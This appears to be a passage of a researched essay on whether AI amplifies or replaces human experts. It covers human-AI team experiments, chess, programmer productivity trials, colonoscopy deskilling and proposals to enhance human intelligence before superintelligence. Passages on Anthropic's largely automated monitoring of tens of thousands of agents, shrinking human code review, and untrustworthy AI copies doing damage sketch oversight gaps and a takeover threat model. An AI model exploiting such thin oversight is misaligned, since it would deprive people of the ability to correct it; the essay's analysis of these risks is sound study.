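A rescue is a wrong AI answer that she corrects, and a spoil is a right one that she changes to a wrong one. With six rescues and eight spoils, the team gets 80 + 6 − 8 = 78 scans right. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she would have judged about 14 of the 20 scans it got wrong correctly on her own. The team would therefore get about 94 right if she knew exactly when to overrule the AI. Her difficulty is recognising which of its answers are wrong.

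She could also raise the score from 78 to 80 by approving everything. The hospital would get better diagnoses, but she would no longer be contributing to them.

### Twenty years of chess teams

Vinge's wish for chess tournaments that admitted teams of humans and programs came true within five years. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played Veselin Topalov in León in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both men, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

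In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at steering the programs and investigating positions where the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than the strength of the player, and the story became a favourite example of amplification.

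Human-computer chess teams still seemed to have a small edge over programs alone in the mid-2010s, but by the end of that decade the best programs did at least as well without human help. There is no agreed date at which the human stopped adding anything. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, so any human contribution is hard to see in the results.

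The ratings explain why. The strongest programs are rated at least 700 points above the best human players, although the two rating lists are not strictly comparable. In the standard formula, a player who is *D* points weaker should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

per game, which comes to less than 2 points in 100 games when *D* is 700. Someone that much weaker who overrules the program will spoil far more moves than he rescues.

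Chess shows that the human contribution can disappear completely, but it is weak evidence of how long that takes in other fields. Chess has fixed rules, an undisputed goal, and programs that can generate their own training examples by playing against themselves, all of which neuroscience lacks.

### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These gave 370 comparisons of people, AI and teams on tasks such as classifying images. To compare such different tasks, they used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*:

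*g* = (average of the team − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. Against people alone, the teams scored +0.64. Against whichever of the two was better alone, they scored −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would be 6.4 points above the person and 2.3 below the better performer.

Teams did worse at making decisions than at creating something. In tasks with a fixed set of options, *g* against the better performer was −0.27. In open-ended tasks such as writing or making images, it was +0.19, though this estimate rested on only 34 comparisons and the true effect could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and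 the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. If the person was better, the team beat both (+0.46), but if the AI was better, the team fell short of it (−0.54). One experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both of these tasks:

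| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 mistakes per 100 answers, and people corrected at least 17 of them. In the hotel review task, people made four more answers wrong per 100 than they corrected. The difference is probably because people who know a subject well also know when to distrust the AI. This weakens the long-run case for amplification, because each improvement in AI will make some tasks less like the bird task and more like the hotel one, where people made the AI's results worse.

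Newer experiments show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI |
| Comparisons with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons that included the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
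| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The margins of error overlap, so the larger loss in 2026 may be chance. Fewer than 9 per cent of the newer comparisons measured how the AI performed alone, so most research on working with generative AI cannot detect synergy. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis to test.

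AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, and they acknowledge that the agents may have misread some experiments. Nobody measured whether closer human involvement would have made the review better or worse.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best evidence from real work comes from programming, since programmers took up AI early and their tools record much of what they do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent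 longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut the time they took by 20 per cent.

AI didn't make these developers faster, but they were experts working on large, familiar projects with the models of early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may still have slowed the developers down.

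The real gain is probably larger than the measured one, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

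Surveys are easier to run than trials but less credible. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median survey respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. For similar reasons, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of model use when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic.

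*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 instead of relying on self-reports. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to double the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for checking) they completed. The average developer went from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because it removes changes that affected everyone in the same month.

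Developers chose when to start using AI, so even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods estimated average gains after adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The extra work does seem to have been real, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance.

Human checking didn't keep up. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The share that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while AI reviewers covered about 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. Human reviewers may have been adding less than people assumed, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many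 defects.

The same thing may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. For changes that did, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of changes from accounts the paper calls "fleet operators", down from about half in early 2024.

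### A quarter of Anthropic's research

Anthropic publishes a measure of how much of its research is done by its Claude models. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

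The 26 per cent therefore describes who carried out the steps. It doesn't measure how much of the progress came from Claude, or how the work would have gone without supervision. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the figure, which it derived from internal records such as Slack messages.

Supervision on this scale is mostly automatic. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. One monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people looked at roughly 50 of them. Another system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These systems screen for dangerous behaviour, and researchers presumably also read their own agents' results, but no group of people could follow a billion actions in detail.

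In November METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Staff used the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had found that AI could not, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

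If this is right, Anthropic's researchers and Claude together outperform either alone, which would be synergy across a whole laboratory. The evidence is hard to check, because the company redacted most of what METR considered most useful. Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, far more than the speedup for the company as a whole. Both figures could be true if about 55 per cent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck.

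### Skills that may fade

People need skills of their own to correct an AI's mistakes, and they may lose those skills if the AI does the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The likely reason is that doctors had come to rely on the AI to mark polyps. But the study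 did not assign colonoscopies at random, so differences in the patients or the season could also have contributed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The figures below are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

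| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Some of the gain seems to remain after they stopped using it, mostly because the doctors with low detection rates did very few of the later examinations. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the group's odds of finding a polyp were only 3 per cent higher than at the start. The doctors hadn't learned to find many more polyps on their own, so the AI amplified them only while they were using it.

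The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding a polyp fell by 31 per cent. For the experienced Norwegians, the best estimate is a 7 per cent fall, with a plausible range from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. That range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as in Poland. However, the studies counted different kinds of polyp, and the experienced Norwegians used AI for only about 180 examinations each, so years of daily use could have a larger effect.

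Losing a skill matters little for most purposes if the tool is always available, but it is a serious problem if the person's remaining job is to catch the tool's mistakes.

### Partners for good, or for now

Defenders of the amplification view can object that these experiments leave out most of what people contribute. The experimenter chooses the task, defines a right answer and gives both sides the same information. Somebody had to decide that the hospital should look for tumours, but the radiologist's score doesn't measure that decision. A scientist with an AI assistant can also ask questions that, like Licklider, she would once have avoided because they took too much work.

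There is some evidence of this division of labour in how scientists use AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026:

| Activity | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
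| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Scientists let AI do analysis and writing more readily than they let it come up with ideas. Not everyone delegates more to AI each year. According to The Decoder, users of Claude's chat service delegated whole tasks more often than they collaborated with it in August 2025, but collaboration later recovered to 52 per cent.

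Defenders can also borrow an argument from economics. Suppose an AI is ten times as productive as a person at analysing data, but only twice as productive at checking results. As long as computing power is scarce, a laboratory gets the most done if the AI analyses and the person checks, even though the AI is better at both. People would then keep moving to the work where the AI's advantage is smallest. The argument fails once computing is so cheap that the AI can do both jobs for less than the person costs.

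Critics reply that people are only doing the work that AI cannot do yet. Scientists may still come up with the ideas themselves because AI is bad at it, and better agents may replace the ones that misjudged so many claims about Alzheimer's disease within a year. AI has already acquired abilities that looked like research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum.

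On this view, goal-setting is one more task that AI could learn. If a model can predict which experiment a scientist would choose after a month's thought, it could choose the experiment for her. She might still have the right to refuse, but if she had no grounds for refusing and had lost the skill to find any, she would be much like the radiologist who approves everything. Licklider himself expected the partnership to last only for a time.

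Successful amplification can also replace people. According to The Decoder, one of the futures Anthropic describes has people keeping control of direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000. The other 9,900 people would need different work unless demand for the company's product grew a hundredfold.

Critics of the view that AI amplifies people currently have the stronger case on short tasks with a clear right answer, where the AI is often better than the person and human involvement tends to make the results worse. Defenders have the stronger case on long projects, because someone has to notice when the work is no longer leading to anything useful. The two sides disagree about whether AI will eventually do better without people on long projects too.

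### Watching the overrules

A laboratory could settle much of this by experiment. It would randomly assign some research projects to continue under human direction and others to AI agents working alone. The agents would work in a closed computing environment, with the same budget as the human-directed projects, and choose their own next steps. Reviewers who didn't know which projects were which would judge the results. The laboratory would repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

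If AI amplifies people, projects directed by people should keep outperforming those without human direction, or the human advantage should reappear in harder projects as it disappears from easier ones. If amplification is only a stage before replacement, the advantage should eventually disappear even in choosing what to study, and it should not return after the laboratory has trained its staff and divided the work sensibly.

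Whole projects are too few and too varied to reveal small differences. Even with simple right-or-wrong cases, a comparison would need about 6,600 cases in each group to distinguish reliably between 78 and 80 per cent. A more practical method is to record each time a researcher overrules an agent, carry out both the researcher's and the agent's choices for a random sample of these decisions, and count how often overruling the agent improved the result and how often it made it worse. A fall in the number of overrules alone would prove little, because reviewers may overrule less when they are busy, and those at the company in He and colleagues' study had twice as much to review.

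The count would also show how long people stay useful after AI first becomes good at a kind of work. In chess, they stayed useful for about twenty years. If that period gets shorter with each new kind of work, until people add nothing even to new tasks, they will have no other work to move to.

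## The proposal to enhance people before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wants humanity to stop developing superintelligence, make some people more intelligent than anyone alive today, and leave alignment to them. He has summarized this as "back off and augment". AI might speed up the biological research, but Yudkowsky would halt AI development first because he expects superintelligence would otherwise arrive long before the enhanced researchers.

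### Halt, enhance, then align

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good. They compare these researchers to alchemists who kept believing they had learned to turn lead into gold. In most fields, experiments expose such mistakes and researchers try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, so the first attempt would have to work.

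Proponents of the plan hope that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to succeed only when it would. Einstein is their example of someone who got a theory right from very little evidence, because he worked out general relativity long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. But he spent about the last thirty years of his life pursuing a unified field theory without success. His intelligence didn't protect him from trusting a wrong idea, so the plan depends on greater intelligence bringing a self-criticism that past geniuses often lacked.

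Yudkowsky and Soares would rather give the alignment problem to enhanced people than to an AI. They think any AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have ordinary human emotions and motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the same site that appeals for biotechnologists and funders, adds that people can to some extent recognise who is kind. It also suggests that enhanced people who failed at alignment might still design better treaties, or speed up medicine so much that there would be less reason to build superintelligence. Critics dispute whether more intelligent people would reduce the danger.

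The plan depends on the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a large group of enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they call trying to keep up with AI "doomed". They also invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about the rest later.

### A survey with made-up numbers

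*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) compares ways of producing such people. Benson-Tilsen is not a trained biologist and warns that the figures in his summary table are "made-up numbers", so his reasoning about each method is more useful than the table.

The proposal's goal is to have many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, nominally an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive has. No test can measure intelligence at that level, because there is nobody to calibrate the test on.

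An old objection holds that if a simple change made brains much better, evolution would already have made it. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in science fiction whose enhanced intelligence doesn't last. He replies that people now have resources that our ancestors lacked, such as electricity and a steady supply of food. A change that made the brain burn more energy might have killed a hunter-gatherer but would do little harm to an office worker. People may also accept trade-offs that evolution selected against, such as having fewer children.

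Reprogenetics is the method he thinks will work. It relies on a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. If an embryo's score is *s* standard deviations above average, and the score has a correlation of *r* with IQ, the expected gain is

gain = 15 × *r* × *s* points.

Existing scores explain about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so *r* is about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third. At that value, an embryo with a score ten standard deviations above average would gain about 50 points. His goal of seven standard deviations is 105 points, so reaching it from average parents would take a more predictive score, stronger selection or both.

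Clinics cannot come close to this by choosing among embryos. The highest score among ten embryos is typically 1.54 sibling standard deviations above their average. The standard deviation among siblings is only about 0.7 times that of the whole population, so *s* is about 1.1 and the gain is between 5 and 6 points. Even that is probably too high, because the scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

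Benson-Tilsen's stronger methods work on cells in a dish. In one, a laboratory would make cells repeatedly shuffle and halve their genes, as cells do when forming eggs and sperm, and keep the best each time. He estimates that this could achieve more than ten standard deviations of selection in a few months for around $100,000, but nobody can yet make cells do this in culture. He considers the main bottleneck to be giving an engineered cell the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that determine which genes are active. Nobody knows how to do this, and an embryo will not develop normally without the right marks.

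Gene therapy could in principle put the same variants into an adult's brain. That would avoid waiting for a child to grow up, but the editing machinery would have to reach billions of neurons without damaging their DNA. The gain would also be limited, because many of the relevant genes act in childhood and some cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

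He expects little from linking a brain to a computer, because no programmer knows what a computer should do with neural signals to make someone better at hard problems. He thinks linking brain tissue to other brain tissue is more promising. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so adding more might help. An implant could connect distant parts of one brain, or connect two people's brains. He guesses that a large effect within one brain would need over a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people might take a hundredth as many connections, but he is unsure whether it would make them much better at hard problems.

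Emulation worries him most. Neuroscientists understand reasonably well what a neuron does within a second, but much less about the slower changes that thinking and learning depend on. Like Bostrom, he fears that a partial success could advance AI or produce a distorted mind, and the danger is greater because an emulation doesn't have to fit inside a skull. One commenter on the survey thought emulation was closer than he implied, citing a prediction market that gave it a 48 per cent chance by 2039. Another replied that such markets are poor evidence about anything more than a year away.

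The survey doesn't estimate what AI would contribute to each method, but much of it follows from the steps involved:

| Method | What AI could speed up | What would stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogenetics | Predicting traits from genes, designing edits, checking cells for errors | Gathering genomes and test scores, showing that embryos develop normally, waiting for a child to grow up |
| Gene therapy in adults | Choosing variants that still matter in adults, designing carriers that reach neurons | Trials long enough to reveal late side effects |
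| Implants | Decoding signals, planning stimulation | Making electrodes that tissue tolerates for decades |
| Links between brains | Translating one brain's signals for another | Surgery, and the practice each brain needs to use the link |
| Emulation | Segmentation, proofreading, fitting models | Imaging tissue, recording from living brains, testing an emulation over months |

Better genetic scores would raise *r*. They improve mainly with the number of people who have both given DNA and taken a test, even though predicting traits from genes seems well suited to machine learning. Nobody has a genome ten standard deviations above average, so any prediction about such a person is an extrapolation, even with more data of the same kind. Variants that each help a little in ordinary people might not add up when a child has nearly all of them.

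### A grant round for enhancement

Enhancement gets very little philanthropic money. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, held a round for what it calls human self-enhancement and empowerment. It expected to distribute $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for technical work and for philosophical research on how people should use the technology. Merge Labs, which wants to connect healthy people to AI, had raised at least sixty times as much in its first funding round.

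The fund hopes that enhancement will let people "keep pace with AI", an aim that Yudkowsky and Soares call doomed. Benson-Tilsen, one of the advisers who recommend projects for funding, instead looks for steps towards enabling people to become world-class geniuses, and prefers reprogenetics. He said he would not support emulation unless somebody changed his mind about safety. A few million dollars could pay for early experiments on the epigenetic problem or for a small team, but not for the decades of follow-up that a new way of making children would require.

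### Twenty-five years to a researcher

The most obvious objection to reprogenetics is that children take too long to grow up. When Benson-Tilsen argued for reprogenetics on the Effective Altruism Forum in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter pointed out that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. By that estimate, an embryo selected at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and become a researcher between 2047 and 2052 at the earliest.

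Forecasts for AI cover a similar span, but many are much earlier. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

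| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | 2032 |
| AGI by a stricter definition (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 |
| Child from an embryo selected in 2026 begins research | 2047–2052 |
| Child from a stronger method begins research, if the method takes 15 years to develop | 2062–2067 |

The last row is more relevant to Yudkowsky's plan, because an embryo selected today would gain only a few IQ points. That row covers only the time until the researchers start their careers, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow them years or decades more to solve the problem.

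Benson-Tilsen replies that it is unreasonable to give AGI more than an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years. He estimates that even if the median forecast were under 15 years, having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about a percentage point.

A simple model makes that estimate easier to judge. Suppose that until AGI arrives, it has the same chance of arriving each year, and that the median arrival time is 15 years from now. Then the chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is 5.8 per cent. To lower the overall risk by a full percentage point, the enhanced researchers would have to prevent a catastrophe in about one in six of those cases, which is optimistic but not absurd. If the median is six years, as on Metaculus, the chance of arrival in that decade falls to 0.7 per cent, so even researchers who always succeeded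 could not lower the risk by a full point. The commenter seems right that the argument is much weaker on short timelines.

A pause would change this calculation completely, and Benson-Tilsen calls it the top priority. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he treats enhancement as the way out of a pause that would not be stable by itself. The pause would still have to last a long time. If it has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 28 per cent chance of lasting 25 years and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 45. At 1 per cent a year, the chances are 78 and 64 per cent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted 30 years, and it covered weapons that were much easier to count than computer programs.

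The remaining reply is that a faster method may be found. Adult gene therapy would be the obvious candidate, because it could start with people who are already good researchers. If it took ten years to develop and test, the first users could be at work in the late 2030s. But its gains would probably be smaller. Benson-Tilsen has said he would like a method faster than reprogenetics but doesn't see one that is likely to work.

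Politics could slow all of this further. Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 45 per cent of the public would support choosing genes to prevent disease and 30 per cent to raise intelligence. One commenter on his post condemned the idea as eugenics, and another warned that people who accept enhancement might treat those who refuse it as inferior. AI can make an embryo safer, but parents, voters and regulators would still have to decide whether they wanted enhanced children to be born.

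### Letting AI do the enhancing

The commenter who raised the timing objection also proposed the reverse order, in which researchers would first build a safe, aligned superintelligence that would then develop enhancement far faster and more safely than people could. This is a sensible way to get enhancement for its own sake, but it cannot help with alignment because it requires an AI that is already aligned.

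A less circular plan would use advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence. If that AI were too weak to transform neuroscience and genetics, enhancement would take roughly as long as it would without it. But an AI strong enough to transform those fields might already be dangerous, or might be able to do the alignment research itself, leaving the enhanced people with nothing to contribute.

The agents of 2026 are nearer the weak end. They analyse data well but draw many wrong conclusions from it, and none has invented a new way of measuring the brain. Amodei's "powerful AI" is near the strong end. If it arrived in 2030 and compressed 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, adult enhancement might be ready between 2035 and 2040. By then, millions of copies of the AI would have been running for years. They could have spent those years working on alignment if they were trustworthy,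 but if they were not, they would probably have done their damage before the enhanced people arrived.

There may still be a useful range in between, because biology is easier to check than alignment. If an AI designs a carrier for gene therapy, a laboratory can test whether it works in cells and then in mice, without trusting the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that alignment has no such test, either for training an AI on the problem or for checking its proposals. People could therefore reasonably use an AI's gene carrier while refusing to rely on its theory of alignment.

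This weakens the dilemma, but only if AI stays in the useful range long enough. Even a very good therapy would need several years of trials, and its users would need more years to learn the field and work on the problem. If companies kept improving their models in the meantime, the models would soon pass out of the useful range. So AI-led enhancement requires a halt almost as much as Yudkowsky's original plan does, though the halt might start later and be shorter.

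### An AI that knows only biology

Another solution would be an AI that is very strong in biology and weak at everything else. Such systems already exist for single tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence far better than earlier methods, but it cannot write a computer program or plan a deception. PATHFINDER, which traces neurons, is equally narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up enhancement.

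Narrow AI would help most where there are many examples and a clear right answer, as in gene prediction and the design of carriers. It would help less with finding a missing epigenetic step or inventing a better electrode, which require noticing an odd result, connecting it with another field and designing an experiment. The AI agents that attempt this kind of work are general language models trained on much more than biology. A system that could do all of an inventive biologist's work might not be narrow in any sense that makes it safe.

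Speed is also a problem. Suppose strong reprogenetics needs 15 years of research, and then 23 years for an embryo to grow up and become a researcher. A narrow AI that made the research ten times faster would cut the total from 38 years to 24.5, so the researchers would start in about 2051. For an adult therapy that needs seven years of research and eight of trials, the same AI would cut the total from 15 years to 8.7, with a result in about 2035. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend much on the details. Narrow AI strengthens the case for reprogenetics only slightly and would do far more for adult methods, if one of them works.

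Some narrow systems also carry their own risks. A model that designs harmless viruses to deliver genes to the brain might help someone design a harmful one. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about research on how the brain represents information, because they suspect that a partial understanding of its "data formats" might inspire AI researchers before biologists had finished decoding them. Better polygenic scores seem unlikely to cause either problem, so a halt could allow work on them with little risk, but emulation would be the hardest project to exempt.

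### The case that emulation comes too late

A memo posted on LessWrong in 2026 concludes that emulated people probably could not help during the transition to superintelligence. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while almost everyone who has studied emulation expects emulation to take longer. The memo's cost figures are rough because Anthropic's Claude drafted most of the appendices that derive them.

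The memo estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over all the thinking, a human emulation would take six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. A one-year scan would need around 16,000 microscopes. Laboratories would have to grow neurons for one to three months before they could start measuring how the cells change with experience, and they would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain.

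The author is most uncertain about learning. An emulation with fixed connections, like those of the simulated fly, might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Small changes in chemistry, such as those from drugs or lack of sleep, noticeably alter how real people think and learn. If the emulation's rules for learning were slightly wrong, it might act like a drunk or insane person, and nobody would want such a mind to supervise superintelligence.

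Emulations would also be expensive, according to the memo. One running at normal speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run it at up to five times normal speed, so an hour of its work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. One per cent of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run about 50 emulations, or instead tens of thousands of copies of a leading AI model.

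Cost is a good objection if emulations have to compete with AI, but a weaker one during a long halt. If computing costs halved every two and a half years, the fortyfold cost gap between the cheapest emulation and a professional would disappear in about 13 years, though a halt that restricted chip-making would slow this. Emulation would also allow many copies of one exceptional researcher, which no salary can buy. The memo accepts that emulations would eventually arrive under a stable halt. In that case, though, spending money on them now would make little difference.

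The memo uses this reasoning to estimate what $100 million would achieve if someone spent it before AGI. The author thinks it would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AGI would soon supersede most of the work. The head start matters only if the halt collapses within that short interval. With a chance *h* of collapse each month, *T* months to build an emulation and a head start of Δ months, the probability is roughly

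*h* × Δ × e^(−*hT*).

This is highest when *h* equals 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months, the best case is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. The author lowers it to 0.3 per cent, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The memo then allows a 1 per cent chance of a world that agrees on a halt and in which emulations are useful, and supposes that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three gives

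0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. The author thinks the first $10 million might be worthwhile but $1 billion would not.

If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, three in a million comes to 24,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $4,000 each. That is close to the cost per life that the most effective global health charities claim. The author's verdict therefore depends on how much better other work on AI risk is, and on the 1 per cent figure, which is a guess. The conclusion about timing is firmer and would hold even with large errors in most of the costs, because emulation has to wait for microscopes, growing cells and animal tests even when AI does the thinking.

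### Emulation as a hedge against a stall

*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from the possibility that AI progress will slow down. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist at the Carboncopies Foundation, takes up an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, because companies were spending far more each year, adapting their chips to AI and quickly improving their algorithms. But they can make most of those gains only once. When a single computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion, spending can grow little faster than the economy, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it may take much longer.

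Koene focuses on the second possibility. If scaling stalls, further progress will need new ideas, and the brain is a working example of general intelligence. He wants researchers to study whole brains because they combine many different mechanisms, such as the circuits that recognise objects and those that store an event after one exposure. He also prefers emulating real circuits to looking for correlations, because researchers could follow a thought through an emulation from beginning to end.

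The hedge costs little compared with a trillion-dollar cluster, and it can work even if emulation doesn't arrive before AI. But it is mainly a hedge for people who want AGI. If Koene is right, the work would first produce better AI designs, which is what Benson-Tilsen fears from a partial success. The LessWrong memo describes this danger as small and estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. But that estimate is an average over many possible futures, and insights from the brain could matter far more in one where scaling has failed and researchers are looking for new ideas.

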